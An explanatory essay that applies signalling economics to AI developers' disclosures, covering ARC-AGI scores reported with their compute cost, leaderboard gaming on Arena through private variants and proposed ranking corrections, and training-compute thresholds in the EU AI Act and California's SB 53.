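# Costly signals and self-deterring reporting in AI developers' capability and safety disclosures

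## How a cost can make a report believable

A costly signal is an action that conveys information because it costs an honest sender less than it would cost a sender whose message is false. Economists developed the idea to study job applicants, and biologists to study peacocks. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that develop AI models also produce many of the figures others use to judge those models, such as scores on capability tests, rates of harmful answers and estimates of risk. Customers, investors and regulators act on these figures, but few of them can repeat the measurements.

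Developers often gain from an inflated report, which gives a figure better than their own evidence supports. But a high capability figure can also trigger a legal duty or an expense, and a developer that keeps the figure low to avoid that burden makes an understated report. One proposed remedy is a coupling, a rule or practice that ties the report to a costly quantity measured separately, such as the computing power that went into a model or the developer's liability. The aim is a self-deterring report, one for which exaggeration costs the developer more than it gains, while honest reporting costs little.

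### Why free claims carry little information

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In it, a sender knows some quantity and a receiver has to act on what the sender says about it. Both know that the sender wants the receiver to overestimate it. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) restates the result that the receiver in such a conflict always loses some information. From the sender's messages, the receiver can learn only which range the quantity falls in.

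Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer wants readers to believe its score is ten points higher than it is. If readers took exact figures at face value, a developer with a 60 would announce a 70, so readers don't trust exact figures. At most two messages remain credible: "low", for scores under 30, and "high", for scores over 30. Readers who hear "low" guess 15, and readers who hear "high" guess 65. A developer with a score of exactly 30 wants readers to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one message. Developers below 30 prefer "low" and those above prefer "high". If the developer wants readers to overestimate its score by 25 points instead of ten, even these two messages stop being credible and readers learn nothing.

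Nobody in the example believes a falsehood. Readers guess correctly on average, but they can't tell a 35 from a 95. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, therefore class this kind of outcome as hiding information and reserve the word "misinformation" for something else.

### Spence's diploma

A cost can restore the lost information. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, an employer cannot see which applicants produce 1 and which produce 2. Reaching an education level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

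The less productive worker skips the diploma if 2 − y* is less than 1, so the threshold y* must be above 1. The more productive worker gets it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so the threshold must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, even if the education teaches them nothing. At a threshold of 1.5, for example, the less productive worker would end up with 0.5 by studying and the more productive worker with 1.25, while either would end up with 1 by not studying.

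The diploma is informative because studying costs one kind of worker y and the other only y/2. If it cost both the same, any threshold that attracted one would attract the other, and the employer would learn nothing from the diploma. A large expense is therefore weak evidence unless we know for whom it would have been larger.

But with a threshold of 1.5, Spence's able workers do each give up 0.75 purely to be recognised as able. Is that sacrifice what keeps the signal honest?

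### Who has to pay

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they burden the animals that carry them, an idea that became known as the handicap principle. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) quotes the later, more general version: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which each extra bit of display burdens low-quality males more than high-quality males. Grafen presented the model as a vindication of Zahavi, and most biologists accepted it as one.

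*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) uses a toy model to show that honest signals need not be costly. In the model, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but signaling a higher quality kills it. Every animal then signals its true quality at no cost, because the penalty for exaggerating deters it. Real costs do not jump from zero to death, so the paper also constructs smooth cost functions with almost the same effect. With these, the cost of an honest signal can be as small as one likes, provided the cost climbs steeply just above the animal's true quality.

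Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) later proved this point in general in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They split the cost of a signal into its level at the honest signal and the way it changes around that signal. Honesty constrains only the change: asking for slightly more must add as much cost as benefit. The level can be high, zero or even negative, in which case honest signalling benefits the sender in its own right. Penn and Számadó go further and argue that Grafen's model never supported Zahavi, because the males in it signal without waste. That dispute in biology doesn't affect the conclusion for reporting rules, which is that a cost borne by honest senders is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

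Lachmann and colleagues conclude that low-cost signals can work between parties with conflicting interests when the receiver can verify the claim, and that costly signals fill in when it cannot. They compare the sparrow with the peacock. A sparrow's black bib indicates how well it fights and takes very little to grow, but other sparrows can test the bib by picking a fight, and they punish cheats. A peahen has no such test, because a mate's genetic quality shows only in the offspring, much later. The tail therefore has to be costly to grow, even for honest peacocks. A test score that an outsider can reproduce resembles the bib, while a claim about how a model will behave over years of use is closer to the tail.

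They add two complications that recur whenever people design such rules. The first is that senders keep finding easier ways to produce a signal, so the cost of production falls over time, whereas they can't reduce a cost that receivers impose. The second is that receivers make mistakes. If sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds get into damaging fights, and the more steeply the cost rises at the point where a signal is accurate, the more each misreading hurts them.

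Self-deterring reporting in the sense used here aims at the sparrow's arrangement. The liar faces the cost, and the honest developer mostly does not.

### A model of exaggeration

Most real lying costs fall somewhere between zero and prohibitive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists three sources: the risk that an audit catches a false statement and leads to a penalty, the time and money that falsification takes, and reluctance to lie. All three can grow with the size of the lie.

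Suppose each point in a published score earns the developer b, in sales or reputation. Exaggerating by x points costs it kx²/2, where k measures how heavily the costs of lying weigh on it. A tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing, but each further point costs more than the one before. At an exaggeration of x, one more point costs about kx. The developer keeps exaggerating until kx equals b, so it exaggerates by b/k points.

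With b = 2 and k = 0.5, each developer exaggerates by 4 points, so a true 60 becomes 64 and a true 70 becomes 74. Readers who know b and k can subtract 4 from every score to recover the truth. No developer gains from the exaggeration, yet each bears a cost of 0.5 × 16 / 2 = 4. A developer that stopped exaggerating would still do worse, because readers would take its honest 60 for a 56, and it would lose 8 to save 4. Kartik finds the same pattern in a much more general setting, where almost every sender exaggerates, receivers discount what they hear, and telling the truth makes a sender look worse than it is.

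Kartik and colleagues find a similar result in a fuller version of the model, in which the sender wants the receiver to overestimate the truth by b and the receiver works out what each message means. Exaggeration is zero at the bottom of the scale, where a sender has nobody below to distinguish itself from, and rises towards b/k as the true value increases.

Two things complicate the subtraction, even when every developer has the same k. One is credulous readers, who take the 64 at face value and act on it. Kartik and colleagues show that such readers can cause exaggeration even without a lying cost. A sender that cares about its audience's average belief exaggerates by b divided by the share of credulous readers. To raise that average by 2 points when one reader in ten is credulous, it overstates by 20 points.

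Kartik proves that when the scale has a maximum, readers cannot fully recover the truth, however high the cost of lying. The best senders run out of room to exaggerate, so they all send the highest message. In the example, with a maximum of 100 and evenly spread true scores, every developer above about 93.5 would report 100. Readers could no longer rank these developers, who are the ones they most want to rank when a test is nearly solved.

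### When developers differ in their talent for exaggeration

So far every developer has had the same k. In practice, one company may have more staff to tune a model to a test, or less to fear from the courts. If such a company has k = 0.25, its exaggeration doubles from 4 points to 8, and it reports a true score of 60 as 68. A rival with k = 0.5 reports 67 and ranks lower, even though its true score is 63. Readers can no longer correct for exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount, because they can't tell whether to take 4 or 8 points off a reported 68.

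Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this situation in general. Senders in their model differ in two ways: in the action they would take if nobody were watching, and in how cheaply they can push that action up. They call the second gaming ability. What the receiver sees is a mixture of the two. As the stakes rise, the mixture reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action that the receiver cares about. The same thing happens in the example when b changes:

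| Reward per point (b) | Report of the developer with a true 63 (k = 0.5) | Report of the developer with a true 60 (k = 0.25) | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 64 | the true 63 |
| 2 | 67 | 68 | the true 60 |
| 4 | 71 | 76 | the true 60, by five points |

The table also suggests a remedy, which is to make less depend on the report. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2020) analyses a decision-maker who sets in advance how strongly decisions will respond to a figure that people can manipulate. Decisions are most accurate when the figure gets less weight than would seem right once the reports are in. A small cut from that weight does almost no harm to the decisions and noticeably reduces gaming. When gaming ability is unrelated to true quality and manipulation is severe, the best weight is about 79% of the one that would seem right.

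A policy of giving reports less than full weight is hard to stick to. Once the reports are in, the decision-maker does better by using them fully, and developers who foresee this will game their reports accordingly. A regulator might bind itself to a rule, which competing customers generally cannot do.

### The first false point

In this model, a higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but never eliminates it. When k rises from 0.5 to 20, developers still exaggerate by a tenth of a point, because a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to that cost.

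If every exaggerated point, including the first, instead costs a flat 2.5 and earns 2, a developer loses 0.5 on each one. Nobody exaggerates, and a true 60 is reported as 60. Differences between developers also stop mattering, as long as each faces a flat cost above what a point earns. For a report to be self-deterring, the first point of exaggeration must cost more than it earns.

Setting the cost wrong does more harm when it is flat. If each false point costs the developer 1.9 and gains it 2, every false point is profitable, and the developer exaggerates to the top of the scale. With a rising cost, exaggeration grows gradually with the size of the error. Outsiders rarely know what a point of reputation is worth to a company, so a flat cost must be set well above the estimated gain, which penalizes honest mistakes heavily.

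### The audit condition

Costs that fall on liars alone require somebody to find out who lied, and auditors err in both directions. Suppose a lie earns G and a penalty costs F. An audit leads to the penalty with probability p if the developer lied and with probability q if it was honest. Lying then yields G − pF on average, and honesty yields −qF. Honesty pays better when

(p − q) × F > G.

To deter lying, the penalty multiplied by the difference between a liar's and an honest developer's chance of suffering it must exceed the gain from lying. For example, if a lie is worth $10 million and the chance of a penalty is 30% for a liar and 5% for an honest developer, the penalty must exceed $40 million. If a noisier test raises the honest developer's risk to 20%, the penalty must exceed $100 million. Honest developers could then expect to lose at least $20 million each, twice the gain from lying,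 so few would join voluntarily. A larger fine deters lying but increases honest developers' expected losses, while better measurement deters lying and reduces those losses.

The developer must also be able to pay the damages it might owe. A company that cannot pay them in full is judgment-proof, and the part it could never pay does not deter it. If the developer in the first example has only $30 million to lose, the audit adds only $7.5 million to the expected cost of lying. The lie is worth $10 million, so lying is profitable.

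Whether a fine deters a lie also depends on the size of the lie. With the first pair of probabilities, a fixed fine of $48 million adds $12 million to the expected cost of lying. If each false point earns $2 million, the fine deters a five-point lie, which earns $10 million, but not an eight-point lie, which earns $16 million. Deterring the larger lie would require auditors to catch it more often or the fine to grow with the size of the lie.

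Small lies are hard to deter when measurements are noisy. If repeated runs of the same test vary by a couple of points, an auditor can hardly tell a true 60 from a 59 reported as a 60. A developer is then almost as likely to be fined for the honest report as for the false one, so no realistic fine makes the first false point unprofitable. Auditing a noisy measurement therefore tends to produce the same result as the earlier model, in which the cost rises with the size of the lie and developers exaggerate by a few points, even where the written rule forbids any exaggeration. If the report is itself a probability, a proper scoring rule can avoid the need to decide who lied. It scores the report against what later happens, and the true probability gets the best expected score.

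### When the sender pays

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies a different classification to AI, taken from the scholarly literature on signalling. It separates four kinds of cost, mainly by when the sender pays:

- Tying hands is a public commitment whose price comes later, and only if the sender breaks it. A public promise to test models is one.
- A sunk cost is a price the sender pays at the outset whatever happens afterwards, for instance on a large testing facility.
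- An installment cost is a price the sender pays continually over time and cannot recover, such as the upkeep of a system that accounts for the chips in its data centres.
- A reducible cost is a price the sender pays at the outset that later benefits can offset. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

The scheme was developed for questions about intentions, such as whether a government will carry out a threat, and it fits questions of fact, such as a test score, less well. Knowing when a cost is incurred is not enough to tell whether it is higher for a liar than for an honest sender. Tying hands comes closest to the toy model of Lachmann and colleagues, since a sender that keeps its word bears little cost, but it works only if somebody notices a breach and the penalty is then large enough to hurt. Honest and dishonest developers both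 bear a sunk cost, so it can separate them only in Spence's way, if the spending is harder or less rewarding for those whose claim is false. An installment cost is useful in practice because it leaves a continuing trail that outsiders can measure. A reducible cost may be as easy for a liar to recover as for anyone else.

### Four questions for any coupling

1. Does exaggeration raise the cost? A bill that stays the same whatever figure the developer publishes shows that the developer could pay it, and perhaps no more. The comparison that counts is between what the first false point costs and what it earns.

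2. Does someone the developer does not control measure the quantity? Senders wear down the costs they control, as with signals whose cost lies in their production. And if the developer supplies both the score and the spending figure that is supposed to back it, readers have two unchecked claims in place of one.

3. Can the developer shift, cap or recover the cost? An insurer may absorb it, customers may pay it through higher prices, bankruptcy may limit it, or later revenue may refund it. In the model each of these lowers k or F, and exaggeration grows again.

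4. Does the coupling reward understatement? When a high figure brings obligations, b turns negative and the same arithmetic runs downwards: with b = −2 and k = 0.5, a true 60 becomes 56. A badly aimed charge can produce this by itself. Suppose a point earns 2, k is 0.5 for departures from the truth in either direction, and a rule charges 2.5 for every point reported instead of every point exaggerated. Each reported point now loses the developer 0.5, and its best report is one point below the truth.

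## Benchmark scores published with the cost of running the test

The simplest way to couple a model's test score with the cost of running the test is to publish the two side by side. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, has done this since December 2024 for its ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of ARC Prize, introduced the test format in 2019. Each task in the first two versions is a visual puzzle. The solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

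ARC Prize runs the official tests itself and keeps some of the tasks private, so a developer can't just make up a score. But it can usually raise a recent model's score by spending more, either to let the model reason for longer about a problem or to let it attempt the problem many times and settle on one answer.

### What o3's record cost

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs on the same 100 private tasks, at levels of computation that OpenAI chose. o3 solved 75.7% of the tasks with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had reached 5%.

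An average attempt used about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in both runs, so the extra money spent on the larger run paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* quotes Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, who put the larger run's output at about 43 million words per task.

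ARC Prize knew the number of tokens but not their price, because OpenAI had not yet put o3 on sale. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a cost of $6,677 for the six-attempt run on a separate set of 400 public tasks, which works out at $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model, and the estimate rose tenfold. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported the change for the larger run as a rise from about $3,400 per puzzle to as much as $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the price again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. Multiplying the same token counts by each price gives these costs per private task:

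| Price applied | Per million tokens | Six attempts (75.7%) | 1,024 attempts (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,600 |

ARC Prize's table still mixes two of these prices. It lists the six-attempt run on the public tasks at $66,772, but 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost $8,880.

### The version that went on sale

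OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it within a week. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model solved 41% of the private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. It had tuned the released version for chat and other products, and it did not offer customers as much computation as the preview had used. It had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks.

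The released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks at the high setting, but got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard. The tasks the model answered first tended to be easier, so the 82% would have overstated its ability. If the missing answers had been counted as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

The December scores were accurate for the system that ARC Prize tested, but they were a poor guide to what customers would get. A buyer who expected 87.5% from o3 in April would have been more than 30 points too optimistic. The published cost was the best available warning, because a configuration that costs thousands of dollars per puzzle is unlikely to be the one on sale.

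### What readers learn from the cost

At the December 2025 price, the six-attempt run cost about $35 for each task it solved. The larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more tasks in every 100, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. Someone who saw only the two scores might have thought they came from two models of different ability.

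A benchmark score alone reflects both a model's ability and its developer's willingness to spend, and a reader can't separate the two. This is an example of what Frankel and Kartik call muddled information. Publishing the cost with the score lets readers compare models at a similar cost, or see how much one model's score improves with more spending. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects each model's points at different reasoning levels. The lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

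Publishing the cost of a test doesn't stop a developer from buying a higher score. OpenAI chose the larger run and announced its result. The developer pays for the test whatever it later says about the score, so the cost doesn't penalize exaggeration. In the b/k model, publishing the cost lowers b, the reward for another point, because informed readers give less credit for points that money bought, though readers who see only the headline still give full credit. It doesn't change k, the weight of lying costs.

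ARC Prize also set a $10,000 spending limit for its public leaderboard, which worked even if readers overlooked the cost figures. The 75.7% run qualified and took first place, while the 87.5% run did not appear on the chart. Such a limit restricts how far developers can raise their scores by spending more, provided the measured cost is accurate.

### How the cost can mislead

The price per token is the weakest part of the measurement. ARC Prize can count tokens, but the developer sets their price, and for an unreleased model someone has to guess it. The table above shows a tenfold range in cost for identical work. At the March 2025 price, the six-attempt run on the 100 private tasks would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit it had qualified under. ARC Prize called cost an initial proxy for efficiency and expected the industry to find a better one.

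If a developer wants test runs of a model already on sale to look cheap, it has to charge its customers the same low price, and the revenue it gives up grows with sales. But a company already selling at a loss to win customers gets the low test cost at no extra expense. This check doesn't apply to an unreleased model, which has no customers. OpenAI gave ARC Prize credits for some of the April 2025 tests, but free testing is less of a problem because a cost calculated from list prices is the same whoever pays.

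The cost per task also leaves out what a developer spends before the test begins. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, in July 2026, when the previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format had become public, so training on similar puzzles may also have contributed. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers that pattern consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. If Anthropic did train the model this way, the expense would be part of training compute,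 the subject of the next section, and not the cost per task.

The published cost of a test can also leave out human effort. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness that people had built by hand for the purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The cost of running the model would not include the hours spent building the harness.

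### From cost per task to efficient play

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. The released version of o3 scored under 3% on it, at $1.22 per task on the low setting and $2.52 on medium. ARC Prize also runs a competition in which every entrant has the same small computing budget, so nobody can raise their score by paying for more attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% among 1,455 teams, with the winning system costing about $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the top score was 91.25% and four teams had passed 85%.

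ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 and puts part of the cost into the score itself. A model has to play simple games without instructions, working out the rules and the goal as it goes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the model gets

(human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions, a model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A model that tries moves at random therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually finishes the level. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%.

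The formula penalizes actions in the game but not the reasoning between them, so a model can think for as long as its developer will pay for. The cost in dollars therefore still adds information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Unlike with o3, the higher score cost less, because the model needed fewer moves at maximum effort and each move it avoided saved a call to the model.

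The harness made an even larger difference. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. A second type, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Other models show similar gaps:

| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning carried over |
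|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI produced the 38.3% score itself in July 2026, after objecting that the official harness discarded its model's reasoning after every action. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings open to all of a company's customers are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported" (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

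That condition matters because the cost alone would not reveal the change of harness, as the 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run. A developer can choose which score to advertise, and OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. The figure is correct for that setup, but it is of little use for comparing the model with a rival that ran on the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, not GPT-6.2 Astra, led on the standard harness in December 2026 with 81.2%, as Faisal reports.

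Scores on the older versions of ARC-AGI now do little to distinguish the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* for October and November 2026 includes five models from three developers that all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. When scores are clustered near the maximum, the cost of reaching them may be more informative than the scores themselves.

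### When extra attempts leave no trace

The 1,024 attempts behind o3's record showed up in its bill. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a developer could make many attempts without readers seeing any sign of them. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength R and model A beats model B with probability

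exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Volunteers supply the votes, so once a developer has built a variant of a model, entering it costs little.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they tightened their rules. When they added the released version, it ranked about 32nd.

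Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Arena before the Llama 4 release. They argued that a developer could test many variants and publish only the best result. They also entered identical copies of one model, and one copy ranked several places above the other. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, add that the copies' margins of error overlapped, but Arena did not rank them as tied.

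The operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer, and that a company that chose to test more variants was not treating the others unfairly. They also objected to simulations that assumed all the variants were equally good, noting that the best three-point shooter in a basketball league does not owe the record to luck alone.

### The best of 27

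Suppose that a developer tests variants of equal quality, so that their measured scores differ only through luck in the votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected result of the best variant depends on how many there are:

| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best over the true level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
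| 100 | 2.51 |

On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points above its true level. Hays and colleagues note that the first-ranked model on Arena won 58% of its contests against the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points. Luck alone could therefore account for two fifths of the gap between first and twentieth place.

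The operators' objection changes this result but doesn't remove it. Suppose the variants really do differ, and true quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 11 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 15.6 points, and the highest of 27 scores is about 31 points above the average. On average, luck accounts for half of that lead.

If Arena ignores the private votes and scores the released model only on votes cast after its release, the part of the score that came from luck disappears on average. Hays and colleagues observe that a developer then can't profit from noise in private testing. The real part remains, but it measures what Arena's voters like, which may not be what customers need. And if the developer sells a different version from the one tested, as Meta did, new votes on the tested version don't help the customer.

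A "best of 27" label beside the score would let readers make a rough correction, much as the cost per task does for o3. Arena would know the number because it runs the tests. For an exact correction, readers would also need to know how much the variants truly differed.

### Asking developers to name their favourite

Hays and colleagues study a related tactic that is separate from private testing. A developer can enter several identical or nearly identical models in the public ranking and benefit from whichever does best. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters ten copies while the others still enter one, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%.

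Each copy gives the developer another chance to be lucky, but it also changes the contests that other models face, which can help or hurt. The paper proves that the first effect outweighs the second when there are enough models and votes, provided that the copied model has a realistic but uncertain chance of leading some ranking its developer cares about.

To estimate the possible benefit, Hays and colleagues simulated new votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores. Some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single copy. The gains were largest in specialised rankings such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and where many models had similar scores. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

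Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer submits its models along with its own ranking of them. Arena then calculates scores from the votes as before, but no model may score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. A model's corrected score is the lowest measured score among itself and all the models ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies, A and B, each with a true score of 1400, and lists A first. If the votes give A 1390 and B 1410, the correction lowers B to 1390. If they give A 1410 and B 1390, nothing changes. In both cases the developer's best score equals A's measured score, as if it had never entered B. The same holds for 27 copies. The developer must choose which copy to list first before it knows which will get a lucky score, so on average its best score equals the true score instead of being two standard deviations above it.

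This is close to a self-deterring report, because a false ranking can lower the developer's own scores without anyone charging a fee or proving that two models are copies. If a developer's models have true scores of 1420 and 1400 and it lists the weaker one first, it can expect the stronger one to lose about 20 points. An honest developer loses points only when its best model scores low by chance and limits the next one's score.

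The paper proves that, whatever rankings developers submit, none of them can gain much by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model. The limit on this gain is proportional to one over the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. The remaining gain comes from the way an extra entry changes the other contests. In the simulations this effect averaged about zero, although a few mid-ranked models still rose by around two places.

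If developers rank their own models correctly, the correction never increases the largest error in any model's score. In simulations, it came closer to the truth than Arena's current method on all six rankings tested. When Hays and colleagues added errors to the developers' lists, this advantage shrank as the errors grew and vanished once the number of wrongly ordered pairs roughly equaled the number of models.

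Developers may also have a reason to rank their own models falsely. Suppose a company has a strong model that only it can run and a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. Neither can lead the overall ranking, but the weaker one could lead the ranking of downloadable models. If the company honestly lists the stronger model first, an unlucky score for that model would also lower the weaker one's result, so the company does better to list the weaker model first.

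This incentive fades with enough votes, but by then copying has little benefit anyway. Hays and colleagues offer two variants of their method. One ignores the developer's list where the votes already clearly separate two models. The other applies the correction separately within each ranking, which makes honest reporting the developer's best strategy even with few votes, as long as the developer enters one copy of each model. That variant can order the same two models differently in different rankings, which may confuse readers.

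The guarantees cover only models that enter together. If a developer could enter one copy, see its score, and then add a new copy at the top of its list, it could repeat this until a copy got a lucky score. To prevent this, Arena would have to restrict later changes to the lists. You-Rank-We-Rank removes rewards for luck, but it does nothing about a variant that voters actually prefer, which Meta's experimental conversational Maverick may have been.

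### Why an entry fee would favour the rich

A flat fee for each variant would not favor good models, although it looks like a simpler answer to a problem that starts with nearly free attempts. The fee is the same for a good model and a bad one, whereas Spence's diploma cost able workers less. The developers who gain most from a higher rank will therefore buy the most entries, whatever the quality of their models.

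Suppose that an entry costs $10,000, all variants are equally good, and luck has a standard deviation of 11 points. A third entry raises the expected best score by about 3.1 points and a fourth by 2 points. A small developer that earns $4,000 from each extra point will pay for the third entry (worth about $12,400 to it) but not the fourth (worth about $8,000). With three entries, it can expect a best score 9 points above its variants' true level.

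A large company with many more customers might earn $60,000 per point. It would buy 28 entries for $280,000 and could expect a score 22 points above its true level. The two developers' models are identical, yet the large company's would appear 13 points better. Raising the fee would reduce both developers' entries, but the ranking would still favor the developer with the larger market as long as it could profitably buy more entries than the other. A fee high enough to stop the large company from buying a second entry, about $370,000 here, would also exclude any small developer that couldn't afford its first.

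A charge that rose with each additional variant would be less harmful, because first entries could stay free. If Arena spent the money on collecting more votes, four times as many would halve the standard deviation of the scores, and so halve the advantage that every developer gains by chance from extra entries.

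## Training compute as a check on capability claims

The cost of a test run excludes what the developer had already spent on the model. Much of that money pays for training compute, the arithmetic that computers do to adjust a model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behavior). Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Leading models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

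People who want to tie capability claims to a costly quantity usually start with training compute. Chips and electricity are expensive, operations can be counted, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are hard to hide because they need big facilities and a lot of power, and that governments can restrict access to the chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to count or restrict.

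A developer pays as much for a training run that goes badly as for one that goes well, so a large compute figure doesn't show that a model is good. A small figure is more informative. If a developer claims a leading model but reports a hundredth of its rivals' compute, it has inflated the model's scores, understated the compute or found a much better method, and outsiders need to find out which.

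### Thresholds that penalize high figures

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A model with these capabilities is classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative.

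California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and developers that cross it must disclose safety information. Ansari reports that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommended raising the EU threshold to the same level. According to Ansari, compute for leading models also doubles about every six months, so the tenfold gap between the two laws equals about 20 months of growth.

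Both laws impose burdens only when the compute figure is high, so they reward understating it, mainly near the threshold. A developer at half or ten times the threshold gains little by slightly understating its figure, but one at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP avoids the EU's extra duties by reporting about a tenth less.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines let providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as, in their best judgment, the true total is within 30% of the reported figure. A true total of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP is within 30% of a reported 0.97 × 10²⁵. A developer that deliberately reported the lower number would break the rule, but an outsider could hardly distinguish this from an honest error.

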